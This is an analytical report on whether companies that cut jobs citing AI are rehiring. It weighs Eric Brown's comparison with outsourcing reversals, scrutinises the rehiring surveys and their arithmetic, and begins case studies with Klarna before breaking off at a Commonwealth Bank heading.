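# Outsourcing reversals as a precedent for rehiring after AI layoffs

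## What is the argument that compares AI job cuts with outsourcing?

From the 1990s onward, many companies paid outside firms to run their computer systems or answer their customers' calls, and some later took the work back. In the 2020s, employers began to cut jobs and cite artificial intelligence (AI) as the reason, and some have since hired people to do the same work again. A few writers treat the older episode as a precedent for the newer one. In *What You Lose in the Tunnel*, the technology consultant Eric D. Brown (2026) argues that companies are repeating an old mistake, but that it is now harder to reverse. Companies that had outsourced work could recover the skill from people who still practiced it, but those that give the work to a machine may find that no such people remain.

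### Terms

Outsourcing is paying an outside company to do work that a firm's own staff used to do. Offshoring is moving work to another country, either to an outside supplier or to the firm's own office there. A bank that staffs its own call center abroad has offshored the work without outsourcing it. Backsourcing is bringing outsourced work back inside the firm.

An AI-attributed job cut is one that the employer says it made because of AI, whether or not AI now does the work. Bussewitz (2026), in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts*, lists Microsoft, Barclays and the supermarket chain Kroger among the companies that announced such cuts in 2026. Some employers on that list cut jobs they considered redundant, while others cut jobs to free up money for AI, which they could do without AI taking over the work.

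News reports use the word "rehire" loosely for two different outcomes. A refilled role is a job that the company cut and later filled again, with the former holder or someone else. A rehired person is a laid-off worker who returns to the same employer, in the old job or another. If an insurer cuts a claims desk and a year later hires a stranger to run it, the insurer has refilled the role without rehiring the person. The stranger may be competent but lack what the previous holder knew about that insurer's customers and systems. Much of this is tacit knowledge, which people use in their work but have not written down and often cannot fully state. Where the stranger comes from also matters, and the term "labor pool" here means all the people, at any employer or none, who can do a given kind of work.

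### The count and the forecast

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that US-based employers announce each month and sorts them by reason. According to its *Challenger Report August 2026* (2026), employers cited AI for 116,175 of the 529,914 cuts they announced from January through August, or about 22%. AI was the most cited reason in that period, ahead of market and economic conditions at 105,335. The AI total was already more than double the 54,836 cuts that the firm's *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) lists for all of 2025.

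The monthly count also varied widely. There were 38,579 AI-attributed cuts in May alone, a third of the eight-month total, according to a summary by the exchange operator CME Group (2026). In August there were 3,462, the fewest since December 2025. A few large announcements can evidently change the monthly count a lot.

Challenger's count has two limitations. It tallies announcements, so it records the announced figure even when an employer plans to spread the cuts over several years. CME Group urges caution partly because the count does not separate cuts planned for the short term from the rest. The count also relies on the reasons employers give, and employers may have motives for preferring one explanation to another. The headline of Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) contrasted the total through July with labor data that, in the trade publication's view,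 did not support it. *Invoice Enclosed* (2026), a blog post from CERIAS, a security research center at Purdue University, paraphrases a similar observation that Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, had made earlier, that the AI label often made ordinary cost-cutting look better.

The total has kept rising since then, mostly in November. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, puts all announced cuts through that month at 692,510. Using the same data, *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), from the Chinese financial site CFi.CN, reports that employers attributed 142,393 of these cuts, or 21%, to AI. November accounted for 20,992 of the AI-attributed cuts, more than sixteen times the October figure, and most of the companies responsible were outside the technology industry. Such plans can extend years ahead. Procter & Gamble, for example, recently announced that it intends to shrink its product-supply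 workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030 through automation.

Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, forecast on September 9 that by 2029 employers will need to rehire 30% of the workers they laid off because AI replaced them, "often at a significantly higher cost." It argues that job cuts save money in the short term but deplete the supply of trained successors and erode what an organization knows about its own work. Because labor force growth is flat or declining worldwide, Gartner expects employers to then compete hard for the people they need and pay more to recruit and train them. It published no method with the figure, so it is hard to judge how reliable the 30% is.

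The forecast and the Challenger count also measure different things. Human Resources Director's *Companies that made 'too deep' AI cuts warned of costly rehires* printed both, but taking 30% of 116,175 would not give a sound estimate of how many workers will return. Gartner's 30% applies to people whom AI replaced, a narrower group than everyone whose employer cited AI, and its forecast is not confined to the United States. The forecast is also of a need to rehire, which employers may not act on. Human Resources Director's *When AI redundancies backfire* reported an earlier Gartner forecast that counted companies rather than workers. It predicted that by 2027 half of the companies that attributed customer service cuts to AI would hire staff for similar functions, perhaps under different job titles. A company would satisfy that prediction by hiring back a small fraction of the staff it let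 go.

### Brown's premises

On September 15, six days after Gartner's forecast, Brown published the article that supports these worries with an argument from history. Brown writes a newsletter and sells consulting services on a website headed "Technology Decisions & AI Strategy." Brown therefore has a commercial interest in the argument, because readers it persuades may seek advice before automating anything, though this doesn't make the argument wrong. Brown's work on outsourcing also goes back further than that of most people now writing about AI and jobs. In 2011, Brown published an interview with the chief information officer of the railway Canadian Pacific about the aftermath of outsourcing there.

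The title comes from a road west of Denver. The interstate there runs through the Eisenhower Tunnel, while an older road over Loveland Pass takes half an hour longer even in good conditions. A driver who always takes the tunnel loses nothing, because the pass will still be there next time. Brown argues that skill is different, because a group of people who know how to do a job breaks up if nobody employs them.

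Brown's article is short and informal, and it does not number the steps of its argument. The following is a fair reconstruction, with a note on which steps evidence could confirm or refute.

Premise 1 (factual): Companies that cut jobs because of AI are already refilling a good many of them.

Premise 2 (factual): Outsourcing taught companies the same lesson a generation ago.

Premise 3 (factual): Outsourced knowledge survived on the supplier's payroll, and for that reason alone companies could buy it back.

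Premise 4 (partly true by definition, partly factual): When a machine takes over work, the knowledge of how to do it does not pass to any other workers, so the company has nobody it can hire to get that knowledge back.

Premise 5 (factual): Nobody is now learning the work, either at the company that automated it or at the rivals it would hire from.

Conclusion (a forecast): The option to rehire, which companies had after outsourcing, is closing.

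Brown bases the claim that companies are already rehiring on a February 2026 survey of 600 human resources professionals by the firm Careerminds. The survey asked about roles, so the claim is about refilled roles and could be true even if few of the people who lost their jobs returned. Readers can check the claim against the survey by looking at whom it asked and what group each percentage is based on.

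Brown draws the lesson of outsourcing partly from Canadian Pacific and partly from research on backsourcing, which found in nearly every case that companies complained of lost expertise, lost control and higher costs. Brown also says, from personal observation, that outsourcing "devastated most of the IT groups" Brown saw. The historical record can be checked for how often companies reversed their outsourcing as well as why, but the article gives no frequency. Because the precedent rests on companies that brought work back in-house, the argument also needs to account for those that didn't.

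The argument depends mainly on the survival of outsourced knowledge. When a company outsourced its IT department, somebody at the supplier still ran the systems every day, and so kept the skill and added to it. Over the years, a supplier could come to understand the work better than its client did, a gap known as knowledge asymmetry. A client that wanted the work back had to close that gap, and Brown holds that it could do so only because practitioners still existed and were for hire.

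This argument depends on two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that suppliers' staff preserved the knowledge, which seems likely enough, at least where they kept doing the same work. The second is that backsourcing companies got the knowledge from those staff. A company might instead have rehired its own former employees, relied on a few specialists it had never let go, or trained new people from scratch. If companies mostly recovered in these other ways, suppliers' staff mattered less than Brown supposes, and the lack of such staff in the case of AI would matter less too.

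Premise 4 combines a point that is true by definition, that a machine has no payroll, with a factual claim, that the knowledge has nowhere else to go. But the laid-off workers keep the knowledge, and for some time they remain in the labor pool, where their old employer or another one can find them. How long they stay there and how quickly their skill fades if they do other work are factual questions that Brown does not discuss. Brown's argument instead concerns their successors, the people who "would have spent the next five years learning it" and now cannot. It therefore describes a gradual loss, which might be hard to see in a company that reverses its decision within months.

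The argument then depends on whether new people are learning the work anywhere. Outsourcing by one company, or by a hundred, left the labor pool roughly intact because the suppliers were part of it. If every employer automates the same task at once, no one new joins the pool. As evidence that this is happening, Brown says vendors are selling most of the other companies "the same plan this quarter." That describes what vendors pitch but doesn't show how many companies have bought it and then stopped hiring beginners. Figures on junior hiring across an occupation would test the premise far better than any one firm's experience. Brown also addresses the common reply that companies can automate the routine 90% of the work and keep people for the hard 10%. Brown argues that people learn to handle the hard cases by doing the routine ones.

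The conclusion has a stronger and a weaker form. The web page's description reads "the escape hatch is closing," which suggests that companies will soon be unable to rehire at all. In the article, Brown warns that a company will look for somebody with the skill "and find out what it now costs." On this weaker reading, the people exist but are scarce and expensive, which is close to Gartner's position. Evidence of rising pay for experienced workers would support the weaker claim without establishing the stronger one.

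The argument also depends on an assumption not listed among its premises, that companies will keep needing people for this work. If an employer never needs its old staff again, losing the chance to rehire them does it no practical harm. Brown thinks the need will last because AI systems carry out a task well once someone has chosen the right one, but are still poor at making that choice. This is also a factual claim, and it concerns a technology that changes quickly.

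The argument relies on a similarity and a difference between outsourcing and AI job cuts. Companies regretted outsourcing and now regret cutting jobs for AI, but they could recover outsourced skills through the supplier's staff, and AI has no such staff. Evidence that AI-attributed job cuts are turning out well would weaken the claimed similarity. Evidence that companies often failed to recover outsourced skills, or recovered them without the supplier's staff, would weaken the claimed difference, even if all the argument's claims about AI were correct.

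### What Brown concedes, and what Brown proposes

Brown concedes one difference in AI's favor, which is that customers are less locked in. Vendors will make this point, Brown writes, "and they're right." Much of the misery of outsourcing came from contracts that could run for seven years, make every change slow and expensive, and tie the client to a supplier with no reason to hurry. Nobody signs seven-year contracts for AI, and a customer can switch vendors within weeks.

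The concession weakens the argument, though perhaps only slightly. If long contracts caused much of the regret over outsourcing, companies that buy AI have one less reason to expect the same regret. But a company that switches vendors only replaces one AI system with another, and one that cancels its service still has to find and train staff. Flexibility might help by letting a company change course sooner. After six months, it can look for its former employees while they still remember the job, which a company locked into a seven-year contract could not do.

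Brown offers a test rather than a rule against automation. Before automating a process, a company should ask who currently learns from doing it and where else they could learn the same thing. Suppose an insurer wants AI to settle its simple claims. If only experienced adjusters handle those claims, and they learn nothing new from them, automation takes away no training. If trainees handle them, the insurer has to ask whether the trainees could learn the same judgment elsewhere, such as in another department or at a competitor. If they couldn't, automating the process "shuts down the only place that skill still gets taught," in Brown's words.

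The test is easy to apply inside the firm but rather difficult to apply outside it, because no insurer knows what its competitors plan for their trainees. It also doesn't settle whether to go ahead. A company may decide that the savings justify the loss, and Brown doesn't object to automation itself. The test only ensures that somebody considers the loss, which no vendor's proposal mentions.

### Other uses of the comparison

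Little commentary from August to October 2026 argues for or against comparing AI-attributed job cuts with the reversal of outsourcing. The closest parallels to Brown's article are undated or somewhat older, and they disagree with it on some points.

Martin Colyer of the human resources consultancy LACE Partners drew the comparison before Brown did, in an undated article for Tech Monitor. He compares AI job cuts to the offshoring of call centers in the 1990s, when banks, telephone companies and utilities moved them overseas to save money. Many reversed course within a few years and advertised their domestic call centers as a mark of better service. In his account, offshoring had made service worse, and the companies that noticed early gained market share. Colyer expects the cycle to repeat faster with AI, with more at stake for customer trust and regulatory compliance. He does not contrast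 the two on whether companies can reverse course. They could after offshoring, and he thinks a company can keep that option with AI by running people and AI side by side for a while. Even so, rehired staff may cost more and be less loyal.

*Are We Outsourcing Our Brains to AI*, a post for ISACA, the professional association of IT auditors, takes a more pessimistic view of outsourcing itself. Its writer, who also wrote the book *Outsourcing Information Security*, argues that a firm that keeps no in-house ability finds it difficult, slow and costly to bring the work back, and sometimes "virtually impossible technically." The writer extends the worry to AI, as Brown does, but their accounts of outsourcing are hard to reconcile. Brown's contrast with AI requires outsourced knowledge to have been recoverable, whereas the ISACA writer thinks it was recoverable only where the client had taken care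 to keep some of it.

The research firm Forrester connects AI and offshoring differently. Its *Predictions 2026* predicts that employers will quietly reverse half of AI-attributed layoffs, "with jobs returning offshore or at lower wages." ITPro's *Analysts warn AI layoffs could spark a new wave of offshoring* presented this as a possible revival of offshoring. Forrester's forecast concerns where the refilled roles will go and doesn't draw on the history of outsourcing reversals. It also assumes that workers abroad can still do the work, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody anywhere is learning it. If Forrester is right, employers will refill many roles but rehire relatively few of the people they laid off.

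Two other writers use parts of the comparison for different purposes. *We've Seen This Before*, by atomicdotdev, compares software work in the AI era with the offshoring wave of the 2000s and draws a lesson about code, which is that companies are still paying, twenty years later, to move programs from that period into systems they can maintain. The programmer Daniel Lemire (2026), in *If you don't have the factories, you lose the expertise*, writes about trade. Economists told rich countries that they could give up the factory jobs and keep the design work, and Lemire replies that designers eventually gather where the factories are. He agrees with Brown that expertise stays with the people who do the work, but he is more pessimistic about what happens to those who send the work away, even when somebody else is still doing it.

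One can worry about the same loss without comparing AI job cuts to outsourcing. In July, CERIAS cited reversals at companies such as Ford to argue that employers had discarded judgment and were paying to get it back, but it never mentioned outsourcing. Maria Colacurcio, the chief executive of Syndio, wrote in *We laid him off. Then we hired him back* (2026) about one employee who logged back in to find the restructuring announcement still in his inbox. By late October the reversals were being called the "AI boomerang," although Bussewitz cautioned that nobody really knows how common they are.

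Others choose a different precedent or blame a different cause. An essay in People Matters, a human resources publication, looks to the dot-com crash of the early 2000s to understand the present layoffs and questions whether AI alone explains them. In *Forget AI*, Trajkovski (2026) contends that offshoring is the real threat to Australian jobs, because work that people can do from home can also be done in countries with lower wages.

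## Have a third of companies that cut jobs for AI already rehired?

According to the summary attached to Brown's article, a third of the companies that made AI-led cuts have already refilled a quarter to half of the roles. This figure comes from a single survey and probably understates how many of the surveyed companies reversed course, because it leaves out a slightly larger group that refilled more than half. Many readers also take it to mean that laid-off people got their jobs back, but the survey did not measure that.

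Careerminds sells workforce-planning software and outplacement, which helps laid-off workers find new jobs. For *AI-led layoffs* (2026), it surveyed 600 human resources (HR) professionals from February 12 to 14, 2026, all of whom had made layoffs in the previous twelve months. It found that 32.7% of companies had refilled between 25% and 50% of the roles they cut, and 35.6% had refilled more than half.

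### Whom the percentages describe

Among the 600 respondents, 78.8% (about 473) said their organization had laid people off because of technological advances such as AI. The layoffs reported by the other 127 or so had other causes. Careerminds is inconsistent about whether the rehiring figures are shares of the 473 or of all 600. Its report describes the 32.7% as a share of companies that made AI-led layoffs, but the 35.6% as a share of "companies surveyed." Its press release, which appears in HCL Review's *1 in 3 Organizations Rehire for More than HALF of AI-Led Layoffs*, describes both as shares of the organizations that made AI-led layoffs.

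Brown followed the report's wording and treated the percentages as describing two different groups. Human Resources Director's *Businesses rush to rehire staff after regretted AI-driven cuts* added them and concluded that two in three employers that cut staff for AI were already rehiring. A post on Rework's company blog treated the larger percentage as describing only the companies that rehired.

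On both Brown's reading and the trade press's, more than half of the surveyed companies that cut jobs for AI had refilled at least a quarter of the roles, so "a third" is an understatement. If both figures share one base, the share is 68.3%. On Brown's reading, 35.6% of 600 is about 214 companies. Even if those included all 127 companies that cut jobs for other reasons, at least 87 would have cut for AI. Adding the 155 or so that refilled between a quarter and a half gives at least 242 out of 473, or 51%. If all 214 had cut for AI, the share would be 78%. The rate is unknown only on Rework's reading, because nobody has published how many companies refilled nothing.

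The decimals in the report help show how many people answered each question. For a question about costs, Careerminds published shares of 42.37%, 26.69% and 30.9%. Those figures match a group of 472 people split into 200, 126 and 146, or a group half that size, but not a group of 600. Since 473 people reported technology-driven layoffs, Careerminds evidently put the cost question only to them. The rehiring percentages are harder to match. No whole number of people out of 600 rounds to 35.6%, which counts against Brown's reading, but no whole number out of 472 rounds to 32.7% either. A few skipped answers or a rounding error could explain that. It still seems most likely that all the rehiring percentages describe respondents whose companies cut jobs for AI, since other respondents would have had no such cuts to report on.

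### From companies to jobs

Careerminds published the share of companies that refilled roles, but not the share of cut roles that were refilled. Limits for the share of roles can be calculated with two assumptions. The first is that both percentages describe the same group of companies, so that the remaining 31.7% refilled between none and a quarter of the roles they cut. The second is that every company counts equally, whatever its size.

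The lowest possible share puts each company at the bottom of its range:

0.356 × 50% + 0.327 × 25% + 0.317 × 0% ≈ 26%

The highest puts each at the top:

0.356 × 100% + 0.327 × 50% + 0.317 × 25% ≈ 60%

On these assumptions, the companies refilled between 26% and 60% of the roles they cut. The second assumption is weak, though. Suppose nine companies each cut ten jobs and refill them all, while a tenth cuts 1,000 and refills none. Nine in ten companies have fully reversed their cuts, but together the ten have refilled only about 8% of the jobs. If large employers reversed less often than small ones, the true share could be well below 26%.

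Employers also refill jobs after layoffs that have nothing to do with AI. In late 2025, AZ Big Media's *Serial layoffs are the new normal, 8 in 10 HR leaders say* reported on a survey about layoffs in general. Within twelve months, 49% of respondents' companies had refilled up to a quarter of the roles they cut, 35% had refilled 26% to 50%, and 12% had refilled 51% to 75%. If the unexplained 4% could have refilled any share, the same arithmetic puts the average share refilled at roughly 15% to 43%. That range is lower than the one for AI cuts, but the two overlap considerably. Some of what people now call AI reversals may therefore be companies cutting too many jobs and then hiring again, as they do after other layoffs.

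Job postings also suggest that companies commonly advertise for new workers within a year of announcing layoffs. Orgvue, which sells organizational planning software, collected recent US LinkedIn postings from 48 Fortune 100 companies that had publicly announced layoffs between August 2024 and June 2025 (Orgvue, *The AI Hype Check*). According to Albany CEO's *The AI Hype Check* (2025), 46 of the 48 were hiring again and had posted some 58,000 roles in July 2025 alone. A posting doesn't mean that anyone was hired, and many of these would have been for different work from the jobs the companies had cut.

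### How far to trust the survey

Careerminds did not say how it found its 600 respondents, and the group looks unusual because nearly four in five blamed technology for their layoffs. In a Gartner (2026) survey of 321 customer service leaders, taken in October 2025, only 20% had reduced staff because of AI. Company filings suggest an even smaller role. Orgvue's *Fortune 500 companies struggling to deliver tangible benefits from AI* (2026) examined the annual reports of 475 large US companies. Among those that had restructured, fewer than 10% mentioned AI or automation in connection with the restructuring.

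These measures aren't strictly comparable. Careerminds asked about "technological advancements like AI," which could include an ordinary software upgrade. A company with several rounds of layoffs also needed only one of that kind to answer yes. Companies may also prefer not to discuss automation in a filing. But the gap is so large that it would be unwise to apply the Careerminds percentages to employers in general.

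The survey's evidence on speed is also flawed, because its design practically rules out slow reversals. According to Careerminds, 52.1% of HR leaders said their organization had refilled eliminated roles within six months and a further 17.8% within three, while only 2.1% had waited more than a year. The firm takes this as a sign of how quickly companies discovered their mistake. However, it had selected people who made layoffs in the previous twelve months, so hardly any of their companies could have waited more than a year. The share of refilled roles could also still rise, because some companies had only just made their cuts.

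Some of the report's headings overstate its data. One reads "75% of organizations found AI redundancies cost more than they saved," but only 30.9% of respondents said that rehiring had cost more than the cuts saved, while 42.4% broke even and 26.7% came out ahead. The first two groups add up to 73.3%, but the companies that broke even did not lose money. Careerminds adds that the figures exclude lost productivity and morale, so the real results may be worse than respondents reported. Layoffs in general may save less than they appear to. Albany CEO cites Orgvue's estimate that, counting all costs, companies pay an average of $1.27 for every dollar they save by cutting staff.

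The finding that nine in ten employers have regrets also needs careful interpretation, because an employer can regret how it cut jobs without regretting the decision to cut them. Only 8.4% of respondents would repeat their restructuring unchanged, but 50.3% would make selective changes, such as cutting different roles, and 41.2% would definitely approach it differently. AI had fully replaced the roles without operational problems according to 21.4% of respondents, while 66.1% said it had replaced some of them and 12.3% said the layoffs had caused more problems than they solved.

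Brown also reports that 54.6% said the cuts weren't worth making because the technology needed more human oversight than expected. Careerminds describes the figure that way too, but lists it among the reasons layoffs fell short of expectations. Respondents may have picked the extra oversight as a problem without judging the layoffs a failure. The figures on lost skills are closer to Brown's main concern. 32.9% said they had lost critical skills and expertise with the people they laid off, and 28.1% said the remaining staff could not fill the gap. The two groups may overlap, so the share that reported at least one of these losses could be anywhere from about a third to 61%.

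Careerminds stands to gain from the conclusion that companies should plan their workforce better, and its report ends by recommending its own planning software. But it also sells outplacement services, which depend on layoffs, so its interests are mixed. The inconsistent bases and the 75% heading are better reasons for caution than the sales pitch.

### What other firms counted

Several other firms have published figures on rehiring, but these are hard to compare directly because each firm counted something different. Orgvue's *New research exposes the complexity of deploying AI systems in the workforce* (2026) reports a survey of HR managers. Hong's Fortune article *AI rebounding* (2026) gives a result from the staffing firm Robert Half. Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* reports an analysis of employee records by the workforce software company Visier. SHL, which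 sells tests for assessing workers and job applicants, polled workers, and SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026) describes that poll's method.

| Data | Source of the data | Period | What the firm counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careerminds | 600 HR professionals who had made layoffs | February 2026 | Companies that refilled at least a quarter of the roles they cut | 68.3%, if both figures share a base |
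| Orgvue | 300 HR managers in the US | September 2025 | Companies that rehired staff after making cuts for AI savings | 32% |
| Robert Half, in Hong | US hiring managers | 2026 | Companies that cut positions because of AI and reinstated the same or similar ones | 32% |
| Visier, in Axios | Records of 2.4 million employees at 142 companies worldwide | Trend since 2018 | Laid-off people who returned to the same employer, whatever the reason for the layoff | 5.3% |
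| SHL, in SmarterArticles | 2,036 employed adults in the US and UK | June and July 2026 | Workers who say AI replaced them and the same employer asked them back | 19% in the US, 13% in the UK |

The Orgvue and Careerminds figures are hard to reconcile. Orgvue's percentage is less than half that of Careerminds, though one would expect it to be higher. Orgvue set no minimum share of jobs, so it would count a company that brought back a handful of people, while Careerminds required at least a quarter of the roles. Orgvue collected its data five months earlier, when companies had had less time to change their minds. It also described the rehiring as a result of AI savings that failed to appear, which would exclude companies that rehired for other reasons.

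Orgvue's 32% figure may be based on few answers. Orgvue surveyed 300 managers, and 74% gave economic conditions or company restructuring as the primary reason for redundancies. That leaves at most 78 whose main reason could have been AI. Orgvue did not publish how many companies the 32% was calculated from, but if it was close to 78, the figure represents about 25 companies.

Robert Half surveyed far more people. The 32% appears to come from its April survey of more than 2,000 US hiring managers, which an independent research firm conducted and which is described in Robert Half's *Two-thirds of U.S. employers plan to increase hiring in second half* (2026). Hong reports the figure as a percentage of managers whose organizations had eliminated positions because of AI. Robert Half's *The AI hiring paradox* instead states that "3 in 10 employers" eliminated positions after implementing AI and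 later added them back. Read literally, that would be 30% of all employers, including those that never cut a job for AI. Hong's version is much more plausible, and Robert Half's survey of 1,365 hiring managers in Canada supports it. According to Human Resources Director's *How can employers gain trust of workers rehired after AI layoffs?*, 34% of the Canadian employers that cut jobs during early AI adoption had since reinstated the same or very similar positions.

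Even so, a reinstated position doesn't always mean AI failed. Among the US managers who had reinstated roles, 40% said the work needed institutional knowledge or context that AI couldn't replace, and 38% said it needed more human oversight than expected. But 39% cited increased business demand. A company that automates half its billing department and then doubles its customers may need its old headcount again even if the AI works as planned. Robert Half also earns money when employers hire, so it has a reason to publicize the trend.

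### Refilled roles and rehired people

The surveys of managers mostly concern refilled jobs, but reports about them often say that companies rehired the people they had laid off. Human Resources Director wrote that two in three employers were rehiring "laid off staff." The Washington Times (2026) described the 35.6% who had refilled more than half of the roles as companies that rehired more than half "of those fired because of AI." Careerminds added to the confusion with a heading that most organizations "rehire laid-off employees within 6 months," above text about refilling roles.

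Visier found a much lower figure, with about one in nineteen laid-off employees across its 142 companies returning to the employer that had laid them off. The rate had been fairly stable since 2018 but had recently risen. Visier's Andrea Derler told Axios it was hard to tell why.

The figures for companies and the figures for workers can both be right. If a company cut 100 jobs because of AI and refilled 40 within a year, five of them with the people who had held them before, Careerminds would count it among the companies that refilled between a quarter and a half of the jobs, and Robert Half would count it as having reinstated positions. In Visier's records, only 5% of its laid-off workers would have returned.

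Visier's 5.3% rehire rate includes plant closures and other cuts that left no job to return to, so the rate for AI layoffs alone could be higher. A company that misjudged what its software could do is better placed to invite people back. But no comparable employment records exist for AI layoffs alone, and a survey of managers about roles cannot replace them.

### One in five American workers?

Unlike Visier's data, SHL's poll seems to count people who lost their jobs to AI and were later asked back by the same employer. The research firm Propeller Insights surveyed 1,029 employed adults in the US and 1,007 in the UK. In the US sample, 19.1% said that AI had replaced them and that their employer had later asked them to return. The share was 24% among workers aged 18 to 24.

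Fortune's headline for Hong's article gave the figure as nearly 20% "of U.S. workers replaced by AI," but the article correctly gives it as a share of all American respondents. That makes the result far more surprising. If one in five of all workers had received an invitation, that would be an enormous number of people, whereas one in five of the workers replaced by AI might be quite few.

SHRM, a professional association for HR, equates 5.1% of US wage and salary employment with 7.9 million jobs, which puts the total at about 155 million. SHL's 19.1% would then represent nearly 30 million people. According to Hong's article, Challenger counted 54,836 AI-attributed cuts in 2025 and 121,401 from January through October 2026, or about 176,000 together. The poll implies that roughly 170 times as many people were both laid off and asked back.

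The Challenger count misses AI layoffs that employers never announce or that they attribute to something else. But it would have to miss more than 99 of every 100 AI layoffs to explain the gap between its total and SHL's figure. SHL's figure is also nearly four times the 7.9 million jobs that SHRM considers at high risk of displacement. It therefore can't be a sound estimate of how many Americans were replaced by AI and then asked to return.

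Respondents may have understood the question loosely. Someone whose tasks went to an AI system and later came back to them could reasonably say that AI had replaced them for a while. Others may have repeated an employer's explanation without knowing whether it was true. Careless answers in an online poll can also make a rare experience look more common than it is. And because SHL polled only people with jobs, it left out laid-off workers who were still unemployed, including those whose employers never invited them back. The poll therefore cannot show what share of laid-off workers are invited back, even if every answer is accurate.

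The percentages cover workers whom employers asked to return, whether or not they did, although Canadian HR Reporter's *Are you sure you should be cutting those roles?* (2026) describes "AI rebounding," SHL's name for the trend, as workers going back to the same job. SHL also asked what it would take to bring them back. *AI rebounding will cost more* (Tilo, 2026) reports that 51% of the workers AI had replaced wanted a substantial pay rise, 42% specific job security guarantees, and 40% full transparency about how the employer would use AI in their role. In the US, 30% wanted an apology or acknowledgment from leadership, according to SmarterArticles.

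Only 8% said they would refuse under any circumstances. But SHL's Lucy Beaumont told Bussewitz that many people don't want to return to a company that laid them off. Perhaps they would rather not return but would for enough money. PropertyCasualty360's *AI layoff regret is surging but will employees return* (2026) cites a separate MyPerfectResume survey of more than 1,000 US workers, in which over 55% considered returning to a former employer a smart career move.

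These answers are more useful than the 19.1%, though they come from about 330 people at most if SHL asked only those who reported an invitation. They suggest that refusals alone don't explain why so few laid-off people return. Employers may not ask them back, or may not offer acceptable terms. In Bussewitz's article, Brooks Holtom, a management professor at Georgetown University, advised workers to seek a one-year renewable contract with a payment if the employer ends it early. A company that wants its former staff back may have to offer more than their old salary.

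### Regret and forecasts

Reports from two firms that 55% of employers regret their AI layoffs may be weaker confirmation than they appear. In 2025, Orgvue surveyed 1,000 senior decision makers at medium and large organizations. HRTech Cube's *55% Regret Layoffs Tied to AI Adoption, Survey Finds* reports that 39% had made employees redundant as a result of deploying AI, and that 55% of those, or about 215 of the 1,000 leaders, admitted to wrong decisions about the redundancies. Admitting to some wrong decisions is also milder than regretting the layoffs altogether.

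Later that year, Forrester used the same percentage in its predictions for 2026. ITPro describes it as the share of companies that regretted cutting staff in favor of automation, and Briefly's *AI layoffs to backfire* as the share of employers that "regret laying off workers because of AI." Neither account identifies a Forrester survey behind the number. Forrester could plausibly have taken it from Orgvue, since the number and subject match and Orgvue's figure came first, but it may also have found the same percentage independently. Until someone establishes a separate source, it is safer to count the two as one measurement.

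By contrast, Forrester only predicts that employers will quietly reverse half of all AI-attributed layoffs. Stan (2026), in *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced*, presented this as already happening in a headline that also said employers were paying people less to come back. The headline referred to the same people being rehired, whereas Forrester expects some of the jobs to go to other people offshore.

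Forrester's forecast of half refers to layoffs, whereas Careerminds' figures of 32.7% and 35.6% are shares of companies. Careerminds nonetheless set its results beside the forecast, as though companies were on course to fulfill it. The fairer comparison is with the calculated range of 26% to 60% of roles. Half falls inside that range, so the Careerminds data can neither confirm the forecast nor rule it out.

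In February, Gartner forecast that half of the companies that cut customer service staff because of AI would rehire by 2027. Rework repeated the forecast without limiting it to customer service. The survey Gartner published with the forecast helps show the scale. If 20% of customer service leaders had cut staff because of AI and half of those rehired, only one organization in ten would have both cut staff and rehired. Most of the leaders said their headcount had stayed steady while they served more customers. Gartner's September forecast of 30% counts workers instead of companies and has a later date, so it would be a mistake to average it with the others or to treat agreement among them as evidence.

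### How common rehiring is

Refilling some of the jobs cut for AI appears to be common. Orgvue and Robert Half asked different respondents different questions, and both put the share of such companies at about a third. The match is a coincidence because the measures differ, but the two results suggest that the practice isn't limited to a few well-known cases. Only Careerminds supports the claim that most of these companies have reversed a substantial part of their cuts, so that claim deserves much less confidence. Beaumont told Bussewitz that companies don't always announce reversals, so some probably never become public.

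There is no good estimate of how many of the jobs have come back, and the number of laid-off workers who have returned is even less certain. After layoffs of all kinds, about one person in twenty returns. Even if the rate after AI layoffs were several times higher, most of the people laid off would not get their jobs back.

Brown's first premise, that companies are already refilling many of these roles, therefore holds in a weaker form. It supports the rest of the argument less than one might expect, because companies that refilled jobs within six months were hiring while plenty of people still knew the work, whether or not they hired their own former staff.

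## Why did companies reverse AI job cuts, and would today's AI change that?

Surveys can count refilled roles, but they reveal little about what went wrong at any one company. Most accounts of the trend therefore rely on the same few employers: the Swedish payments company Klarna, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the carmaker Ford and the technology company IBM. The companies' own statements support a more modest story than the popular one. Klarna recruited people for work it had given to AI. Commonwealth Bank withdrew its job cuts while the affected staff could still keep their jobs. Ford and IBM hired people but did not describe the hiring as reversing AI layoffs. All four kept using AI rather than returning to the way they had worked before.

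### Klarna

In February 2024, the buy-now-pay-later company Klarna announced that an AI assistant was doing as much work as 700 full-time customer service agents. The assistant, which ran on OpenAI's technology, handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, about two-thirds of Klarna's customer chats, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*.

In 2025, Klarna began recruiting human agents again. According to Bussewitz, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, acknowledged to Bloomberg News that the company had relied too heavily on a chatbot to cut costs. Service quality was apparently the problem, because Siemiatkowski also conceded that putting efficiency first had lowered it.

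Klarna's figure of 700 agents measured its AI assistant's workload, but the popular account treats it as a mass firing. Bordoloi (2026), in *The AI Boomerang*, writes that Klarna had fired 700 people and then had to start rehiring. In November 2025, months after Klarna had resumed recruiting, Siemiatkowski put the figure at 853 agents and the savings at about $60 million, according to CXM (2025). If the figure counted dismissed workers, the increase would mean that Klarna had fired another 153 agents while recruiting new ones.

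Klarna's human support work also came back in a different form. Siemiatkowski said in mid-2025 that people would provide a VIP service while AI answered the easy questions. Sacra describes an Uber-style staffing test in which Klarna recruits agents from among its customers and lets them log in on demand. This gives the company extra cover at busy times without a large permanent support department. It is unclear how many people Klarna hired this way, or whether any of them had done the job before, so the case is better evidence that roles were refilled than that former workers were rehired.

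Klarna's business has grown since then. Klarna (2026) reported revenue of $1.042 billion for the second quarter of 2026, up 27% from a year earlier, and Retail-News' *Payment* (2026) reports growth of 12% for the third quarter, with a smaller net loss. These results are weak evidence about customer service, since a payments company can grow while its customers are unhappy with the chatbot. At most, the results suggest that the episode did no lasting damage to the business.

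### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

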